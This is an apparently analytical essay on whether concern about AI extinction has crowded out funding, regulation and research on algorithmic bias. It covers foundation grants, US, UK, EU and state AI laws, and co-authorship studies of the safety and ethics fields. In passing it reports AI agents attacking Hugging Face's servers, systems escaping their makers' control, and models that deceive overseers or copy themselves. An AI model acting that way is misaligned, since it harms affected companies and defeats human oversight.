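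Some of this money is also for purposes other than preventing extinction, which a donor could support even while thinking a machine takeover absurd. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on "AI resilience" covers biological threats, cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. The Hewlett Foundation (2026), which isn't among the 13, has announced $100 million over five years to address security risks from AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, such as attacks on hospitals and power grids.

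### Money for social harms

The largest recent pledge on the data bias side is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations, including Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and MacArthur, launched in October 2025 with a commitment of $500 million over five years. Its five priorities are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Bias is not one of them, though the description of security mentions automated decisions about credit and lending. Each member must make grants in at least one of the five areas, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025), so a member can meet its obligation by paying only for work on artists' rights.

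The foundations will make many of the grants themselves, and a smaller pooled fund makes others. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes the pooled fund's first round, in May. The fund gave $500,000 each to organisations including the AI Now Institute, Gebru's institute DAIR, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, whose grant is for AI rules that respect civil rights. Other grants in the round went to the Council on Foreign Relations and to Kinfolk Tech, which works on art and collective memory.

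The fund reserved $10 million for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) launched in September for community-led projects in education, labour, and the arts and humanities. A tenants' group wanting to test a landlord's screening software for racial bias would have had trouble fitting its project into any of those areas. Many of the grantees may study discrimination as part of broader work, but readers can't tell from the announcements how much money goes to it. Counting the whole $500 million as funding for research on bias would greatly overstate the amount.

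Other large sums have even less to do with bias research. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others plan to put $1 billion over 15 years into new AI tools for users such as social workers, parole officers and public defenders. Tools for parole officers could easily repeat the faults of COMPAS, and funding their development does not by itself fund checks on them. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 local non-profits, after $50 million in 2025. The new round pays for community services, arts and journalism.

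Public money for fairness research is less secure. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation and Amazon started a joint programme on fairness in AI, for which each planned to give up to $10 million over three years. In April 2025, under the Trump administration, the agency began ending grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including those for work on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. That policy puts research on algorithmic discrimination at risk. The agency now also helps to run AI Forge, which pays universities to study how to interpret and control AI models. Public money can therefore move from one concern towards the other, but the government's hostility to diversity programmes is enough to explain these cuts, whether or not officials fear extinction.

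### Which totals are comparable

| Year | Funder | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving | $168 million | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Commitments in the same three areas |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving, in Manifund's count | $409 million | Public grants from two funds |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | Expected commitments in the same three areas |
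| 2025–2030 | MacArthur Foundation and nine others (Humanity AI) | $500 million | A pledge covering five broad areas |
| 2026 | Humanity AI's pooled fund | Over $18 million | Grants announced in May, including $10 million for the open call |

Coefficient's three figures are comparable with one another. Its $1 billion for 2026 is several times Humanity AI's average of $100 million, but the comparison can't be more precise because the first figure counts commitments that may last years and the second averages a pledge. It is also unclear how much of the $500 million the ten foundations would have spent on AI anyway. These figures can't be used to calculate a ratio of extinction funding to bias funding, since both sides' totals include a lot of other work. The ratio would probably be much more lopsided if the bias side included only work on bias.

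### Whether the same donors pay for both

None of the ten foundations behind Humanity AI appears among Manifund's 13 main funders of AI safety. This is the best evidence that private funding for one concern hasn't displaced private funding for the other on a large scale. Ford can't have moved its fairness budget into Coefficient's grants for alignment research, because Coefficient's money comes mostly from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

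Coefficient Giving probably wouldn't have spent this money on bias either. Its total giving rose by more than half in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Its other large causes include global health and farm animal welfare, and it says it is increasing its giving to both this year. If it gave less to AI safety, the money would be more likely to buy malaria nets than an audit of hiring software. In September it invited people to start new safety organisations, and it automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Someone with a plan to fight biased lending can reasonably resent that filter, but the money was never available for such a plan.

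Funders also continued to give grants to well-known critics of biased AI after the extinction statement of May 2023. In 2021, Ford gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, it gave the group a three-year grant of $1.33 million, or about $443,000 a year. Ford also gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

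DAIR and AI Now have also received more recent grants. Besides the half-million dollars that Humanity AI gave each of them, the MacArthur Foundation has given AI Now $2 million, Almeida (2026) reports. All this evidence makes a sudden collapse in funding implausible. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on the August 2023 grants before the extinction statement. These organisations are also among the most famous in their field, and their accounts would not show whether a little-known researcher studying benefit claims had lost funding.

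The Survival and Flourishing Fund is one of the few donors that support both concerns. Its main backer, Jaan Tallinn, cares most about extinction, but the fund set up a "Fairness Track" in 2024. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) defines a fair society as one where "morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances". The fund chose separate evaluators for this track because it worried that a committee seeking agreement between left and right would neglect fairness. The evaluators in 2025 included Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, whose reviews of ethics and safety research look for common ground between the two fields.

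According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, its fairness evaluators accounted for $1.8 million of the $34.33 million it recommended that year, less than the $2 million to $4 million it had expected. In 2026 they accounted for $8.02 million of $63.13 million, raising their share from about 5% to 13% while the total nearly doubled. In this one case, money for both concerns grew, but "fairness" here is not the same as bias research. The evaluators' largest recommendation in 2025, $318,000, went to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which works on policy for advanced AI. They recommended $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell.

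The OpenAI Foundation funds both AI resilience and community groups from one endowment, so it could provide a better test. However, it is too new to have a record of moving money between them, and its community grants are not for bias research.

Competition for staff may matter more than competition for donors. Coefficient says the main limit on its impact is its staff's time, and it encourages the organisations it funds to raise salaries so they can attract the best people. A researcher who can measure racial bias in a language model can often learn to test whether it deceives its overseers. Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made 95 grants worth $5.65 million, averaging about $59,000, to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. If many of them came from fairness research, that field would lose people even if its grants stayed the same.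 This is plausible but undocumented, because BlueDot's totals don't show recipients' previous fields.

### Company budgets and teams

Companies have cut teams on both sides. Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics group in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft eliminated an ethics and society team in early March 2023, during wider layoffs, though it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its work on generative AI.

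The timing of the cuts doesn't fit a simple account in which concern about extinction displaced work on fairness. Twitter and Microsoft made their cuts before the pause letter of late March 2023 brought extinction into the headlines. Meta made its cuts later, but fear of extinction is unlikely to have been the reason. None of its leaders signed the extinction statement, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, had publicly argued that AI posed no existential threat.

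Safety teams were not secure either. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after both team leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that products had taken priority over safety. Inside companies, both kinds of team seem to compete more with product development than with each other.

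Companies rarely publish what they spend internally on each concern, and their donations are hard to value. According to Manifund, Nvidia has promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year at Nvidia's own valuation, but researchers can't pay salaries with computing power. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a safety fund of just over $10 million in 2023 and now seems to be closing it.

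### What donors can decide

Coefficient accounts for 72% of the money that Manifund lists for 2025, so AI safety depends heavily on one couple. Moskovitz also put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says it took an early interest in AI because the danger was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Smith (2026) also asked him, in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, why the foundation doesn't do more for American democracy. Berger answered that other donors neglect that cause less. A funder that reasons this way will tend to avoid a subject that Ford and MacArthur already support.

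Donors can also influence what researchers say. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation for one safety researcher because it objected to his public statements. A researcher who lives on grants can face pressure similar to that in Gebru's dispute with Google, which was about an employer's control over a paper.

Donors can pay for work that AI companies have little reason to fund. Redwood, whose researcher helped investigate OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Berger told Smith that this kind of organisation "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

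That independence may become harder to keep. Smith reports an estimate that the planned IPOs of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger estimates that spending a tenth of such a sum each year would come to roughly $40 billion. Much of the money for checking AI companies could then come from people who got rich by owning shares in them. The Astralis Foundation, another safety funder, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient invests in some AI companies, but by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial stake in the policies it supports.

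In their open call, the foundations behind Humanity AI favour projects that use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, over those that depend on a company's closed system. Some of their money also comes from older technology fortunes, such as the eBay fortune behind Omidyar Network.

Both groups of donors also fund journalism. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism in 2025, and Humanity AI gave $500,000 to the Pulitzer Center to help reporters cover AI. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, pays people who make online content about AI safety. A donor can therefore change which concern the public hears about without taking a grant away from anyone.

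## How governments have divided the two concerns

Governments can require companies to work on AI's dangers, while donors can only pay for that work. In October 2023 President Biden addressed both bias and loss of control in a single executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). One of its eight principles was that AI must be safe and secure, another was that AI policy must advance equity and civil rights, and the duties under the two are clearly different.

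| Duty in the 2023 order | Who had to act | Danger it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Report training plans, security measures and test results for the most powerful models | AI companies | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Write guidance on hiring by AI for federal contractors | Department of Labor | Discrimination |
| Write guidance on software that screens tenants | Department of Housing and Urban Development | Discrimination |
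| Report on AI in sentencing, bail, parole and predictive policing | Attorney General | Discrimination and other harms |
| Plan for health AI, including the use of representative data | Department of Health and Human Services | Training-data bias, among others |
| Create a way to record clinical errors caused by AI, including through bias | Department of Health and Human Services | Injury and discrimination |

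The order addressed loss of control in its definition of "dual-use foundation models", the models covered by the reporting duty. It defined these as large general models that could seriously threaten security or public health, and one of its three examples of such a threat was a model that escapes human oversight through deception. Companies also had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could copy itself. The duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, far more than a parole tool would need.

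The reporting duty bound private companies because Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defence. Most of the civil-rights duties were for agencies to write guidance or enforce existing laws. After the order was revoked, a landlord still had to obey the Fair Housing Act, but no comparable federal law required a company to tell the government about a model that might evade control.

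### Revocation

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. The Trump administration's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists 78 orders and memoranda, of which the AI order is the 59th. Its opening cites diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, border policy and climate policy as reasons for the rescissions, and AI appears only in the list.

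Trump signed a replacement three days later. It calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025) and directs officials to find and undo any agency actions taken under Biden's order that might hold back American dominance in AI.

Trump dropped the reporting duty for powerful models and the civil-rights sections on the same day. If fear of extinction had pushed concern about bias aside, he would have had reason to keep the reporting duty and drop only the civil-rights sections.

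In February 2025, Fortune (2025) discussed the possible gutting of the US AI Safety Institute, which was housed in a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Soon afterwards, NIST rewrote its agreement with the outside scientists it worked with. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) cites a Wired report that the new version removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of them. The old agreement had encouraged the scientists to look for discrimination in model outputs, while the new one asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

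That June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* tells the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It mentions neither unfair treatment nor loss of control, and a permanent loss of control is hard to call "demonstrable" because it has never happened. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That description is reasonable for weapons and hacking, the dangers in Biden's order that best survived as federal priorities through 2025.

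### The order on "woke AI"

In an AI plan published in July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, as Brookings describes. The framework is a voluntary guide organisations use to look for faults in their AI systems. The same month Trump signed an order on the language models that federal agencies buy, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025).

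Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the breach has to pay the cost of removing its model. Hinton and Whittaker were already using "existential" in different senses, and the order adds another by calling DEI an "existential threat to reliable AI".

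The complaint is partly fair. The order's main example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. Google's Gemini made similar pictures in 2024. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. This clumsy remedy for bias made the pictures less accurate.

But the order doesn't replace that remedy with a better one. It counts discrimination by race or sex as a form of DEI, so a model that marked down Black men's résumés might technically violate it. But neither principle requires anyone to compare results across groups, which is how researchers found that fault. The order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among objectionable concepts, although unequal access to health care skewed the health-cost software's results. And it doesn't automatically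 cover tools such as COMPAS, which are not language models.

The White House budget office issued its instructions to agencies in December 2025. The seven-page memo sets out what companies must disclose, according to *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump’s ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order* (Kraus, 2025). Trump's order lets a company show that it is neutral by disclosing its instructions to the model or its test results. Fairness researchers could also use these disclosures if agencies shared them.

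Another of Trump's orders, from April 2025, probably did more harm to fairness, though it isn't about AI. In it, he told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law on disparate impact, which covers rules that look neutral but disadvantage some groups. Biased software usually discriminates this way, because nobody tells it to treat people differently by race. Worry about extinction seems unlikely to have motivated the order.

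The American evidence therefore points to a political reaction against diversity policy and regulation. The reaction began 18 months before the attack on Hugging Face, under an administration that was telling companies to build faster. Talk of extinction may still have made it easier for officials to treat "safety" as a matter of weapons and hacking when they started to rebuild federal oversight.

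### Security returns in 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* links the order to concerns about models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, that can find old weaknesses in important software. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), a group led by the National Security Agency drew up the procedure. The White House has kept the procedure secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the government nor the developers have to publish the results or say whether a company took part.

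De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, but she wants the government to publish what triggers one. Export rules have long worked this way for encryption and computer hardware, with public thresholds, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says the administration has not explained how it will check what the companies do. An outside auditor could examine whether a model treats job applicants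 fairly as well as whether its maker can stop it. But the accord followed reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, so auditors are likely to start with control.

CAISI, the government's own testing body, is struggling. It has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

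Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that officials now present model safety as a matter of national security, to be handled with discretion and secrecy. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. His complaint resembles the distraction hypothesis, but it is more convincing about 2026 than the general version is about 2025. Secrecy hinders people who study bias more than people who study hacking, because a security agency can test a model for dangerous skills by itself, while civil-rights groups depend on public evidence.

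Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, might broaden the agenda a little. It has 120 days to report on the risks, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists civil liberties among the task force's subjects, along with cybersecurity and the effects of too much regulation.

### Britain's institute drops bias

Britain fits the distraction hypothesis better than the United States does. In February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He wanted it to study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse.

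Kyle removed bias from the institute's remit but kept loss of control in it, which Trump had not done. He cited a warning in the first International AI Safety Report that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and wrote that "we cannot afford to ignore" such risks.

It is less clear how much the institute gave up. Fortune (2025) reported that its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted it had focused on security from the start. Kyle told reporters that its work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. If they were right, the change took little away from researchers on bias. The same article quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, as "deeply concerned".

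Kyle answered that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, and named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI. Dividing the work is sensible if each part gets enough funding to do its job. The challenge began in 2023 with about £400,000 for all its winners combined, while the Associated Press comparison implies that the institute's budget is now around $80 million a year. The challenge was too small to substitute for an institute, but other British bodies also enforce equality law, so these two sums are not all that the government spends.

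The reasons Kyle gave were mostly about crime and national security rather than extinction, and his department wanted AI to help the economy grow. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, Britain and the United States had declined to sign a declaration on responsible AI.

### The European Union's two sets of duties

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers both concerns in separate chapters. The rules on bias mostly apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that selects job applicants, assesses borrowers or helps the police. Article 10 requires the makers of these systems to use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, to examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to address any they find.

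The Act also requires makers to write down what they assume their data measures, which is meant to address faults like the poor proxy in the health-cost software. Another article covers systems that keep learning from their own results, like the patrol plan that seems to confirm itself. The Act therefore covers some faults that adding more examples would not fix.

The EU AI Act's rules most relevant to loss of control apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

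The Act does not completely separate the two concerns. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to stop it, which is a simple form of control. The Act's introductory text also lists both harmful discrimination and models that copy themselves as examples of systemic risk. But in 2025 the European Commission endorsed a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. The code requires every signatory to assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Discrimination is not on that list, and signatories need only consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further dangers.

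The timetable of the EU's AI Act has separated the two concerns more than its text did. Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for most systems and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

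For 16 months, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores the risk of losing control of its model, while the maker of a hiring tool has no duty under the Act to check its training data. Data-protection and equality law still apply to that tool, and the Act has banned a few practices since February 2025, such as using people's faces to infer their race. The Commission justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and companies needed simpler rules. The delay was a reaction against regulation, but without the hostility to diversity policy seen in the United States.

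### State laws in America

With no general federal law on AI, American states have legislated on each concern separately. California's law on frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most advanced models, took effect in January 2026. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from one incident. The causes it lists include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who are whistleblowers.

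New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also adopted a law for frontier developers. Since January 2026, a separate Illinois law has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring.

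Laws against discrimination by software have met more resistance. Colorado passed the broadest in 2024, requiring both developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators could not agree on how to soften it and delayed it to the end of June 2026. Pressure to narrow it continued. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump used Colorado's as his example and complained that it might force models to give false answers.

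California has relied on regulators instead. Since October 2025, its civil-rights rules have stated that existing discrimination law covers automated hiring tools, and employers must keep the related records for four years. Whether an employer tested a tool for bias can count as evidence in a lawsuit. From January 2027, separate privacy rules require businesses to notify people when they use software for important decisions about them, and often to let them opt out. But in October 2025, two weeks after signing the frontier law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. He said the bill was too broad.

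The number of businesses affected probably explains Newsom's two decisions better than a preference for addressing catastrophic risk over fairness does. A law on frontier AI imposes duties on a handful of very rich companies, some of which support it. A law on automated decisions affects every employer, bank and landlord that buys the software, which gives many more people a reason to lobby against it.

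### Two editions of one report

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, summarises the evidence on AI safety for the governments that have met at the AI summits since 2023. The January 2025 edition had a chapter on malfunctions with sections on unreliability, bias and loss of control. In the February 2026 edition, the same chapter has sections on unreliability and loss of control but not on bias.

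Bengio's team narrowed the report to risks that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. The team dropped the sections on privacy, copyright and the environment as well as the one on bias, so hostility to diversity policy is an unlikely motive. The case supports a mild form of the distraction hypothesis. A government that relies on this report to understand AI risk will now read a lot about systems that escape control and very little about systems that treat people unequally, although the evidence for the second problem is no weaker than before.

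### Rules that serve both concerns

Independent audits can help with both concerns if the law specifies what auditors must look for. Auditors can find bias in hiring software by examining its final decisions, but to judge an agent they need the whole record of its actions, as METR did at OpenAI. Kapoor told the Associated Press that checking whether an agent had booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake it made along the way. De Mooy describes a bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require independent audits and security tests of frontier systems. The bill would not require audits of companies that make parole scores.

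Incident reports suit loss of control better than bias. An attack on another company's servers is a single event that somebody can report. A rejected job applicant usually can't tell that the software was unfair, because the unfairness shows only when someone compares thousands of applicants. Biden's plan to record clinical errors might have helped reveal bias, because hospitals could have searched the collected cases for patterns. Trump's task force is considering whether AI companies should have to report break-ins and attempts to get around their safeguards, but those reports wouldn't reveal a biased health score.

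Liability works well when victims can sue and prove who caused the harm. It gives developers a reason to avoid both discrimination and smaller failures of control, such as the damage to Hugging Face. It can't deter a company from causing extinction, because no court would be left to hear the case. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed directive on AI liability. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their case, whether the harm was a lost job or a crashed network.

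Disclosure may be the easiest rule to apply to both concerns. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which outsiders can use to ask which groups are missing from the data or whether it includes material on making weapons. California's frontier law requires developers to describe their safety tests.

Other rules serve only one concern. Rules that require representative data or grant a right to appeal to a person deal with unfair decisions, while rules that protect a model's parameters from theft or limit what an agent can access deal with dangerous models. Thresholds based on computing power miss tools like the health-cost software, because a hospital can run a harmful scoring model on an ordinary computer.

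## How far apart the two research communities are

A government that wants advice on both bias and loss of control may have to consult two groups of researchers, one in AI ethics and one in AI safety. Roytburg and Miller measured how far apart the groups are by checking who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialise in ethics or safety.

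They searched for 114 phrases typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read the title and abstract of each match and discarded papers that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Two human annotators checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113.

A paper counted as pure safety or pure ethics if all its phrases came from that field's list, and as mixed if they came from both lists. Only 9.5% were mixed. But the lists match the fields only loosely. "Explainability" is on the safety list, for example, so a paper on explaining loan refusals to applicants could count partly as safety research.

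### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. This is a measure of *homophily*, the tendency of people to work with others like themselves. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, about half of collaborations would stay within one field. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the fields lowers both fields' figures but counts only once in the total. For example, if 100 links join two safety researchers, 77 join two ethics researchers, and 36 join one of each, then 100 of the safety researchers' 136 links stay within their field, as do 77 of the ethics researchers' 113. Overall, 177 of 213 links do, which is 83.1%.

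The result is easy to misread. The network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them are mixed, meaning that their work matched phrases from both lists. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which can't be right. Two people who wrote a paper together can't be pure specialists in different fields, because that paper counts in both their records. The links between fields must therefore involve mixed authors, whom the researchers presumably assigned to the side they lean towards. Even someone with nine papers on reward hacking and one that mentions deepfakes would count as mixed.

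Writing a paper together also makes two people more likely to get the same label. If each has written two papers and one of those is shared, half of each person's record is the same, so they will often be assigned to the same field whatever else they work on. A fairer test would label each author using only the papers the pair did not write together. The fields would probably still look separate, but less so.

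### The people in between

Roytburg and Miller also counted the co-authorship steps between people who have never worked together. A researcher is one step from a co-author, two steps from that co-author's other co-authors, and so on. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few individuals and would collapse without them.

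The researchers' own comparison undermines this claim. They kept every co-author link but shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the authors at random, and the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have so many co-authors that routes between almost any two groups would pass through them. The remaining difference of about five percentage points is statistically significant, but far too small to show that the two fields depend unusually heavily on go-betweens. The researchers also report extreme fragility, because the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero when they removed the 100 best-connected authors, but the same happened with shuffled labels.

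The distances between ordinary pairs of researchers are better evidence of a gap, although a modest one.

| Share of pairs connected within | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If the field labels were shuffled at random, 21.5% of the pairs in the last column would be within five steps of each other. The actual share is lower, so the two fields are further apart than they would be by chance. But within five steps, an ethics researcher can reach a larger share of safety researchers than of other ethics researchers. Ethics research is scattered, perhaps because it draws on many disciplines.

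Co-authorship is also a strict measure of contact, because two people can read and criticise each other's work for years without writing a paper together. Roytburg and Miller did not count citations, and they left out journals and company reports.

### Four ways of treating the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the contents of 1,775 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES and 1,780 safety papers. The safety papers came partly from their earlier review and partly from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. They describe four ways a researcher can treat the other field, each with possible merits and drawbacks.

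| Mode | What it involves | Possible merit | Possible cost | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other field | Exposes whose evidence counts and who has power | Personal attacks and caricature | 32 |
| Disengagement | Not dealing with the other field's arguments | Leaves time for technical work and avoids political fights | Stereotypes go unchallenged | 3,373 |
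| Compartmentalised coexistence | Covering both concerns side by side without connecting the arguments | Broad coalitions | Problems that fall between the fields get lost | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Working together on shared problems while being open about disagreements | Each field can use what the other knows | Compromise may weaken both positions | 59 |

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, which were used to sort the papers. The engagement score measured how directly a paper dealt with the other field's positions, and the integration score measured how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high. For example, a paper with high engagement and low integration was classed as confrontational, and one with two low scores was classed as disengaged.

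By this measure, 95.4% of papers were disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other field, but their scores can't detect one. A paper on blurred images, where racial justice isn't relevant, gets the same low scores as a paper whose author despises ethics research. Using one of the other field's methods doesn't count as engagement either. The figure is good evidence that papers rarely discuss the relationship between the fields, but not that researchers are hostile or ignorant. About 25% of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers at least refer to the other field.

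Outright confrontation was very rare, appearing in 26 ethics papers (1.48%) and 6 safety papers (0.34%). One of these papers, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argues that AI often fails at basic tasks. The public quarrel that followed the 2023 pause letter therefore takes up very little of the research literature, though social media and online forums, which the study didn't cover, may be quite different.

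The exact percentages are less reliable than they look. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model's scores using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed, and changed their own score if the reasons convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the second comparison isn't an independent check because the model's reasons had influenced their scores.

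The study's checks included a random sample of only 100 papers that the model had classified as disengaged. If the model was wrong about just 2% of all the papers it classified as disengaged, it misplaced about 67, more than all the bridging papers it found. The study also excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this field a natural candidate for bridging. The amount of bridging may well be higher than the study reports, though still a small part of the total.

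### What each field studies

Some subjects belong almost entirely to one field. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, only ethics papers covered racial disparity, face recognition, or designing systems with the people they affect. Safety papers were almost the only ones to cover outsiders who tamper with an agent's rewards, models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer, and what the world might be like after AI matches human abilities.

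They also found a good deal of common ground, although the fields tend to approach the same subject with different questions.

| Shared subject | What ethics papers tend to ask | What safety papers tend to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Can people understand a decision about them and do something about it? | What is happening inside the model, and can its developers monitor and control it? |
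| Benchmarks | Do the tests measure fair results? | Do they measure reliability, misuse and dangerous abilities? |
| Governance | Who is accountable when a system does harm? | How can a system stay reliable from design to retirement? |
| Training data | Does it include abusive material or other people's intellectual property? | What does the model memorise, and how well does it handle new cases? |
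| Human values | Whose values should a system follow? | How can a system learn what people want from their behaviour or feedback? |

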